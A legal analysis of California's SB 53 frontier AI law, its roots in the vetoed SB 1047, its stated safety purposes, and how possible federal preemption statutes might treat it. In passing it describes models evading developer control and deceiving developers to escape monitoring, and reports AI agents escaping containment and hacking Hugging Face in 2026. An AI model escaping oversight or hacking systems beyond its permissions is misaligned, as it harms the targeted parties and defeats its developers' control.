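SB 53 is clearly connected to SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), begins with SB 1047, calls it the new bill's "predecessor", and describes SB 53 as "much narrower". Two of SB 1047's three sponsors backed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its plan for CalCompute. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, includes letters from the AI company Anthropic and from CalChamber and its allies that compare the two bills. Legislators voting on SB 53 almost certainly knew about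 SB 1047.

SB 1047 is also better evidence than most failed bills. California's supreme court said in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills have "little value" as evidence of what a legislature intended. One reason for caution is that such a bill may have had little support. But majorities in both houses voted for SB 1047, including its findings. The New York bill that Judge Karas refused to consider had not passed both houses.

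In *Pacific Gas*, however, the Supreme Court did not count a failed ballot measure against California's moratorium. SB 53 also came from a legislature elected after the veto, although many members were the same. The bill's backers had changed its method as well. Newsom convened a group of experts after his veto, and committee staff wrote that SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. If a court attributed every reason for SB 1047 to SB 53, a legislature could never fully answer a veto by writing a more modest law.

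Statements about SB 1047 should probably count for more as evidence about SB 53 when they concern provisions that survived. Wiener's 2024 statements about the computing threshold may help explain why the same number appears in SB 53. Statements about shutting down dangerous models are much weaker evidence of why legislators later required companies to publish their safety plans.

An earlier bill's record is most useful when the later record leaves something out, as Vermont's final texts left out safety. California's committee staff still described safety as the goal in 2025, so SB 1047's record would mostly confirm what SB 53's already shows about safety. It might add more on national security, because Wiener spoke of foreign adversaries, but he was defending SB 1047's checks on cloud customers, which SB 53 does not contain.

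## California's SB 53 and its record

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced AI models. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. The experts published their final report on 17 June. In a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced amendments, based on the experts' recommendations, that would require the largest AI companies to be more open. The final text dates from 5 September. The Assembly passed it on 12 September, the Senate accepted it the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

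### Which developers and which risks

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes any later training the developer adds to an existing model. SB 53 drops SB 1047's additional condition that a model cost more than $100 million to train. It puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

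The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

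A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the experts had advised legislators to focus on dangers beyond those of older technologies such as search engines.

### What developers have to do

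A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions follow, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must also explain how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

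SB 53 does not set a level of safety that models must meet, so a company with lenient standards could comply by describing them accurately. But the law does more than require disclosure, because a company that fails to follow its own framework is in violation. Its safety promises therefore become legal duties.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic information such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could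 harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

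- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if somebody dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

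Members of the public may report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary each year. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) pointed out that state reporting laws of this kind do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that speaking out contributed to the punishment,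 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This standard resembles the but-for test Judge Murtha applied to Vermont's legislature, but with a heavier burden of proof.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing this penalty. New York's legislature had passed a bill earlier in 2025 that allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident.

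The remaining part of SB 53 revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. A 14-member consortium would design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the state provided the money.

### The clauses on federal law

Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. It also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

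A more unusual clause lets a developer meet the state's incident reporting requirements by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to address catastrophic risk and its incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The federal document need not require any report to California. A developer that chooses this route but falls short of the federal standard violates state law, even if the federal document is only guidance.

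Committee staff described this clause as letting compliance with federal rules satisfy "this bill", and said it might help bring about a national reporting standard. The enacted wording is narrower. It covers only the section on incidents and does not excuse a developer from publishing a framework or transparency reports.

The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must follow a definition in federal law where doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

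Finally, SB 53 preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". This clause is evidence of the law's subject because the legislature had to describe the area it was taking over from local governments, and it named the management of catastrophic risk rather than transparency or consumer information.

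### Why SB 53 asked for less than SB 1047

SB 53 omits most of SB 1047's direct controls on developers. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not create a state board, require audits, or require checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

Legislative staff explained the change mainly by citing the veto and the expert report. The committee analysis for the hearing on 11 September 2025 quoted Newsom's veto message at length and then compared the bill with the experts' advice, subject by subject. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators voting on the final text, gives the same explanation more briefly. Staff wrote that SB 1047 had tried to regulate frontier models "directly", and that SB 53 took a "narrower, transparency-focused approach".

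The expert group was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group gave policy reasons for transparency. AI companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and the group compared them with tobacco companies, which had hidden their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. Requiring companies to disclose their risk assessments would let outsiders check them and give legislators better evidence for later laws. The group also recommended incident reporting and suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that was not yet illegal. It did not endorse any particular bill.

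SB 53 follows much of this advice, but neither the report nor the veto fully explains the final text. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and its heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. CalChamber and two technology trade groups quoted that passage against the bill, objecting that a small company could build a dangerous model and escape most of the rules. The experts had also emphasised independent evaluation, but the September amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

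Staff said more plainly that those amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed whistleblower protections for contractors and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

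Committee staff did not give federal preemption as a reason for any of this in their analysis. The only hints of such a worry are the clauses on federal law, and the one on federal activity was among the September amendments. Legislators who expected Congress or a federal agency to act might well have wanted to reduce the chance of a conflict. But a clause that accepts equivalent federal rules does not hide the state law's purpose, because a federal rule qualifies only if it is also meant to deal with catastrophic risk.

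Earlier versions of SB 53 required "safety and security protocols", which the September amendments renamed "frontier AI frameworks". The change superficially resembles one in Vermont, where the legislature turned a safety assessment of the state's nuclear plant into a "reliability assessment" after hearing advice about preemption. SB 53's title also refers to transparency, whereas SB 1047's title referred to "Safe and Secure Innovation".

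The resemblance is limited. California's staff openly listed the new name among the concessions to opponents, the definition of a framework still refers to catastrophic risks, and the enacted law uses the term "critical safety incident" throughout. It is therefore unlikely that anyone was trying to remove safety from the record. The name more likely changed because the bill no longer told companies what precautions to take.

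### Safety and the other stated aims

The law opens with sixteen findings, several of which directly describe danger. The legislature found that without care and reasonable precaution, advanced AI might pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It called prompt incident reporting essential so that the authorities would learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". It also found that AI models have advanced in ways that might create catastrophic risk, "which this act aims to address".

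That finding also cites "testimony from legislative hearings on artificial intelligence". In the Vermont case, Judge Murtha gave witnesses' remarks little weight as evidence of what legislators wanted. California's legislature made such remarks somewhat easier to use by naming the testimony as a source of its concern. A court would still have to work out which testimony it meant.

Other findings are about transparency for its own sake. In the last one, the legislature states its intent "to create more transparency" and adds that "collective safety" will also depend on companies taking due care. In an earlier one, it says that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". The legislature also wanted to protect consumers, avoid burdening smaller companies and support an industry that it expected to produce advances in medicine and wildfire prevention.

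These aims are real, but most of them ultimately concern safety. The information companies must publish is largely about catastrophic risk, so the public trust in question is trust that the companies are handling danger responsibly. Committee staff said the bill "focuses on transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". A judge who wanted a primary purpose would probably choose safety, and would need only the findings and that sentence to do so.

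Worker protection is harder to separate from the safety aim than the length of the whistleblower provisions might suggest. Labour unions supported the bill, and it gave employees real rights. But the September amendments left out contractors, and the law's special protections cover only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised this narrow eligibility. A legislature concerned mainly with workers would have had little reason to limit the protections this way. Senate staff called whistleblowers "the last line of defense" when a company put profit or growth ahead of public welfare, which is a reason to protect them for the public's sake.

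CalCompute has the best claim to be independent. The legislature wanted it to support research that benefits the public and to give more people access to computing power. But the law also says that CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and Wiener described it as a place for research into safe deployment.

Another aim was to gather evidence, which fits the law's design well. Committee staff described an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early might be useless and rules made too late might not prevent a disaster. Reports from companies would help the legislature decide what to do next. The legislature also found that smaller companies' models might require "additional legislation" in the future. This aim still concerns safety, but it is more modest than preventing catastrophes directly.

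### What Wiener and the sponsors said before the vote

Wiener's official statement appears in both the committee analysis and the Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53*. He said the bill would help ensure that "innovation is safe and secure" and would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". Members could read this statement before voting, so it is much better evidence than his July press release.

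The Senate floor analysis contains a different statement from Wiener's office, which a court should use with more care. It quotes the experts on "growing evidence" of severe risks, which supports a safety purpose. But it also says that companies would report incidents to the attorney general, who could adjust the bill's scope. The September amendments had already moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and replaced the power to adjust the scope with annual recommendations to the legislature. The statement is a reasonable guide to Wiener's general aim but an unreliable guide to the text senators were about to approve.

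The sponsors' letter in that analysis has the same problem, because it still describes the attorney general's old role. Its account of why the sponsors wanted disclosure, however, also applies to the final bill. The Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and Encode, wrote the letter with a coalition of technology equity groups. They said that companies were managing serious risks without any duty to tell the public how, and that SB 53 aimed to "address and gather more evidence about" those risks. They presented each main provision as one of the experts' recommendations.

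Others who wrote to the legislature gave overlapping reasons. Anthropic, an AI company that supported the bill, argued that competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes, and that common disclosure rules would create "a level playing field". It also said that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement. CalChamber and its allies wrote that they shared the goal of "safe and responsible development" but objected to the means. For example, they thought a $1 million penalty for a possible paperwork error was excessive.

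The votes add little evidence of motive, because the totals don't show how many legislators were thinking about biological weapons and how many about public trust. The Senate's unanimous vote in May also came before Wiener added the transparency requirements, so it cannot show why senators wanted them. The Senate accepted the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan. Senate staff recorded the Assembly's vote as 45 to 7, while the roll call on FastDemocracy lists 59 members in favour, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the first count.

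### Statements and events since the governor signed

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subject, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared with California's. Newsom's signature was needed for the bill to become law, so his reasons have some relevance, but no legislator could have relied on a statement he made after both houses had voted.

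SB 53 took effect in 2026, and its limits soon became apparent when AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the law's four categories of incident, if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, a developer has to report a loss of control only if the model deceived it in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm, but the earlier wording might not have covered this hack either.

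Pho also reported that Wiener thought Newsom had been wrong to reject SB 1047 in favour of a narrower law. A court should give that remark very little weight as evidence of what the legislature intended in 2025, because it is one member's opinion, a year later, about an event that nobody had in mind when voting. At most, it suggests that Wiener had accepted a weaker bill than he wanted.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which described SB 53 as having set "baseline requirements for deploying safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence". This description puts safety ahead of transparency, but it again came later, from someone who had no vote in the legislature. Newsom asked state officials for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent losses of control, on independent checks of companies' frameworks,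 and on a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

Earlier that month Newsom had signed two related laws that left SB 53's duties in place. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and the register will not start until 2029.

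As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have sued any company under SB 53. The first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, and until then outsiders have little official information about companies' compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still has to settle important details, including how much a framework must contain and how officials should sort through incident reports.

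The officials' recommendations came out on 18 November 2026. In the press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office proposed that the state set its own minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt most of these proposals. If it does, the order and the recommendations will be part of the background to that law. The governor's office wrote about danger much more bluntly in them than the legislature did in SB 53's findings.

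## When California's motives could matter under federal law

The Atomic Energy Act reserves radiological safety to the federal government, but as of early December 2026, Congress had not done the same for the safety of frontier AI. California's legislators therefore broke no federal rule by saying that SB 53 was about safety. Several pending bills would limit state AI laws, and a state's motive would matter more under some than under others.

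### Federal law in December 2026

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, for example as burdens on interstate commerce or as preempted by existing federal rules. He also asked White House officials to recommend a federal statute preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The request for a statute suggests that the order could not preempt those laws itself.

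The task force does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a private lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). A federal proposal of July 2026 also criticised state AI laws, specifically mentioning Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Neither the Minnesota law nor the Colorado law was about catastrophic risk.

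The administration has also used political pressure. A frontier AI bill died in the Utah senate after the administration sent a letter about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such pressure cannot displace a law that a state has already passed.

An executive order alone cannot do that either. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, whereas an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush's memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's judgment did not bind Texas. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the clause does not give priority to the enforcement "priorities or preferences of federal officers". Field preemption depends on what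 Congress intended, so a president cannot create it by order.

The executive branch can displace state law when it uses a power it already has. Federal agencies can do so through regulations that Congress has authorized them to issue. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. The 2025 order is neither a regulation nor a foreign agreement.

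Courts so far have little basis for inferring a federal field from everything the government now does about AI, though a developer might argue that they should, especially where national security is involved. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a voluntary programme for testing models' hacking abilities and the sudden use of export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. A voluntary programme and an emergency measure against one company are far from the thorough regulation that can imply a field.

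For now, the safety statements in SB 53's record probably help California. If a developer challenged the law as a burden on interstate commerce or free speech, the state could quote the legislature's findings about biological attacks to show that it had a serious public purpose.

### The bills before Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal transparency and auditing duties on large developers and bar state laws about developing AI models for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

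The bar's wording varies between accounts. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that it covers laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models", and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* also uses "targeting". But according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft itself covers laws "specifically regulating" development. A court could decide whether a law regulates development without considering anyone's motives. "Targeting" suggests purpose, and would give a challenger a reason to cite legislators' statements.

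The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) distinguishes state laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would preempt. It puts SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws in the first group, and California's requirement that developers summarise their training data in the second. State laws in both groups would stop applying, but Congress would replace SB 53 with similar federal duties. Under the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal transparency section would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

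Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a bill with narrower preemption, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its bar on state laws has no expiry date. On 19 November, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

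Senators have been drafting their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A federal shutdown power would not by itself show that Congress wanted to stop states from requiring safety reports.

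The final wording is uncertain, so it is worth testing SB 53 against three forms that a federal statute might take.

### An exclusive field that spares laws with other purposes

If Congress modeled an AI law on the Atomic Energy Act, it would reserve frontier AI safety to the federal government but preserve state laws passed for purposes other than protection against catastrophic risk. SB 53's survival would then depend on its purpose, and probably also on its effect, as in *English*.

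Even under this statute, a court would seldom need statements from the hearings. SB 53's findings and its framework duty already show a safety purpose. The law's effect would probably be enough too, because a company that faces a penalty for departing from its own framework will consider that penalty when it makes safety decisions.

Incident reporting is a closer case, because a duty to report an accident only indirectly affects how a company guards against the next one. California could say that its Office of Emergency Services needs the reports to respond to disasters. But the findings tie the reports to public safety, so it would be difficult to claim that they have some other purpose. The committee analyses would support the conclusion that the purpose is safety, though a court could reach it without them.

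Legislative history might help California defend parts of the transparency report requirement. The reports must include a model's release date and supported languages, which have little to do with catastrophe, and the legislature's findings also mention competition and public trust. A court that reviewed each provision separately, as Judge Murtha did with Act 74, might uphold the requirement to publish these basic facts but strike down the requirement for risk summaries.

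Judge Carney's distinction between concrete safety requirements and laws that do not regulate safety would produce a different division. SB 53 does not fit neatly into either category, because it refers to safety throughout but does not require any particular safeguard. The duty to follow a framework probably belongs with the concrete requirements, because it requires a company to take the precautions it chose. A duty only to publish the framework is closer to the laws she would have left to the states, although its language is still about safety. Under her approach, the hearings would not matter for either duty.

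Statements made at hearings would be decisive for a law that, unlike SB 53, did not reveal its purpose in its text. Suppose California required the legislature's approval before any very large data centre could connect to the electricity grid, and gave the power supply as its reason. If recordings showed legislators saying they wanted to stop dangerous AI models, the case would look much like the one about Act 160. The law's text and immediate effect would be about electricity, so only the record could show a forbidden purpose.

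### A bar on laws by subject

Congress could instead list the subjects that states may not regulate. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, most rules on the use of AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases and use of AI.

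SB 53's frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports fall within these areas on their face. The federal bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. A court would not need hearing statements to apply the bar, because it would apply even if the legislature had passed SB 53 only to attract investors.

A court would still have to interpret Congress's words. SB 53 took effect in 2026, so California could argue that its obligations are not "new". But the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The federal bill's legislative history might therefore settle the point, but the judge would be using it to interpret an unclear statute, not to find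 out whether California had a forbidden motive.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework raises a similar problem. The federal bill's first subject area is the disclosure of safety practices, not compliance with them, so California might argue that it can still hold companies to their promises. That argument would not help the state much, because SB 53 enforces only the frameworks it requires companies to publish. Without the duty to publish, there may be nothing left to enforce. The requirement to disclose basic facts in a transparency report has a better chance of surviving, because the federal bill covers information about a model only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk.

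The June draft covered a broader subject. According to Bullock, it defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. He expects courts to judge state laws under such a clause by how they work. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California could not get around a federal bar on state regulation of slaughterhouses by banning the sale of the meat. On this approach, SB 53's framework duty would be invalid because the framework governs decisions made before release. Reports about incidents after release might survive, since the draft exempted "post-deployment activities". A legislator's explanation of how a provision would work might support a challenger's case, but only as evidence of the law's effect.

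Motive could matter again in borderline cases under a federal statute that preempts state laws by subject matter. The FRONTIER Act exempts general laws only if they "do not target" AI developers. A state could write a law in general terms that in practice covered only those developers, much as an early version of Vermont's Act 74 included a charge on large generating plants that only Entergy would have paid. Statements from hearings might then show whom the legislature meant to target. SB 53 names frontier developers, so no one would need such statements to show that it targets them.

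### A bar on rules "based on" catastrophic risk

A third possibility is a clause modelled on the one for cigarette advertising. It would bar state requirements "based on catastrophic risk" with respect to developing or releasing frontier models.

SB 53 would be easy to challenge over its motive, because California defined catastrophic risk and based the law's main duties on it. A court could see the basis of the rule in the rule itself, as with New York City's compulsory health messages on taxis. California also named catastrophic risk as the law's subject when it displaced local rules, so it could hardly deny this in federal court. Statements by Wiener and committee staff would be further evidence.

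The hearings would matter more if California removed the phrase and instead required, for example, "reliability plans" on the same ten subjects. Even then, a court would have evidence besides the speeches, as with New York City's second tobacco ordinance. Comparing the new plans with the old frameworks would probably be enough.

### Whistleblowers and CalCompute

Statements by legislators and staff could most plausibly be decisive in a challenge to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. These provisions limit how a company treats its employees and affect safety decisions indirectly, as the lawsuit in *English* did. But Vera English relied on an ordinary claim for emotional distress, whereas SB 53 gives special protection to staff who deal with safety risks. Under an exclusive-field statute, a court would have to decide whether the primary purpose of that protection was to help workers or the public.

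The unions' support for the bill helps California's case, but the narrow eligibility and the Senate staff's analysis both suggest that the bill's purpose was to protect the public. As Bullock notes, California law already protected employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 mainly added protection for reporting a serious danger when nobody had broken the law, which suggests that legislators were more concerned about danger than about employment. On this record, a developer would probably win under a primary-purpose test. Judge Carney would more likely uphold the provisions without consulting the record, because they do not tell a company how to make a model safe.

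The FRONTIER Act probably would not preempt California's whistleblower protections. Its list of preempted subjects covers disclosure and reporting by developers, not the treatment of employees who speak out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which is another reason not to read the bill as replacing state protections.

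The June draft is less clear, because it had its own whistleblower section and Trahan's office spoke of raising state protections to a national standard. The federal section covered only reports of violations of federal law, so employees could have lost protection if a court decided that it replaced California's rules.

A clause about rules "based on" catastrophic risk would apply to SB 53's protection for people who report dangers only if the clause covered employment as well as development and release. The text of SB 53 already connects that protection with catastrophic risk, so no evidence of motive would be needed to show the connection.

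CalCompute, a public computing cluster, should survive all three kinds of statute because it imposes no duties on developers, and a state does not regulate AI safety by paying for research into it. That would be true even if every legislator had voted for the cluster out of fear of AI. The answer could change if California used access to the cluster to control private companies. In a 1986 labour case, the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate. If California denied computing time to developers without shutdown systems, a court might examine its reasons.

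### Which court would decide

A developer challenging SB 53 would normally sue California's attorney general in a federal trial court in California, and any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. *Entergy*, a Second Circuit decision, does not bind those courts. If the attorney general sued first to collect a penalty, the developer could raise preemption as a defence in state court. A California judge would have to apply federal preemption law but would not have to follow either circuit's interpretation of it.

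The Ninth Circuit has no single rule about motive in preemption cases. Its closest approach to the Vermont decision is in cases on foreign affairs, a field reserved to the federal government. *Von Saher v. Norton Simon Museum* (2010) concerned a California law that gave people more time to sue for art looted by the Nazis. *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) concerned a similar law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. In both cases the court looked for the law's "real purpose" and found the law preempted, but it relied mainly on the law's text and scope. The art law also applied to museums and galleries outside California, which made it hard to defend as ordinary regulation of the state's own art trade.

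*Puente Arizona v. Arpaio* (2016) is more helpful to states. Arizona had made it a crime to use a false identity to get work, and challengers used the legislative history to argue that the state was really trying to control immigration. The Ninth Circuit accepted that this was part of the laws' purpose. But Arizona also had a serious identity theft problem, and the court refused to strike down the laws on their face. This treatment of mixed motives was probably more favorable to the state than the treatment Vermont received in *Entergy*.

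When a federal statute makes purpose part of the test, the Ninth Circuit examines legislative history more readily. Federal law limits how states and cities regulate towing companies but exempts genuine safety rules. In *California Tow Truck Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2015), the court considered the city's stated aims, its legislative history, and whether each rule was logically connected to safety. Statements about safety help a government defend its rules in such a case. Courts could apply the same method just as well under a federal AI statute that barred state laws because their purpose was safety.

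The Ninth Circuit also used the tobacco clause to strike down a Washington county's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising in 1999. When a federal law bars state or local rules on a subject, the court looks at what the challenged law does. In *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2024), it treated a ban on gas pipes in new buildings as a rule about gas appliances, which federal law prevented the city from making. SB 53's main duties would probably fare no better in the Ninth Circuit than in the Second, because their text names the subject. The choice of court would matter more for the whistleblower provisions, where *Puente* offers California a useful argument about mixed purposes.

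A challenge to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would come before judges who do have to follow *Entergy*. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the legislature amended it in 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Bullock calls its transparency provisions "substantially identical" to SB 53's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a state financial regulator has some power to make further rules. The amended penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

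The title of New York's act names safety as an aim, and its main duties, like California's, concern catastrophic risk. Under an exclusive-field statute, a federal judge in New York could follow Judge Karas in the Hudson River case and look beyond the official purpose to what the sponsors said in debate. But the judge would rarely need to, because New York stated its purpose openly, as California did.

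### Statements made before there was a federal field

SB 53's record dates from 2025, when federal law did not occupy a field of AI safety that legislators had to avoid. A later federal law can still displace an earlier state one. According to McGuireWoods, the June draft would have stopped states from keeping such laws in effect, and the FRONTIER Act would bar their enforcement. Motive would not be part of the test under either bill, so the date of the hearings would not matter.

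If a federal statute depended on a state law's purpose, the date of legislators' statements would matter. California might object that it is unfair to use statements that were harmless when legislators made them. That is a weak reason to ignore the statements, because Congress would be deciding which state laws remain in force, not punishing anyone for a speech. Legislators' statements are also better evidence of their motives when they had no reason to hide those motives.

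The objection is stronger as a warning against reading too much into what the record leaves out. Vermont's legislators knew that they needed reasons other than radiation, so a judge could fairly ask why those reasons were not more convincing. California's legislators had no such need, and if they said little about consumer information or fair competition, they may have thought safety was reason enough. A court should therefore be more willing to credit other purposes that appear in SB 53's text, even if nobody defended them at length. California's record also contains nothing like the concealment that Judge Droney counted against Vermont.

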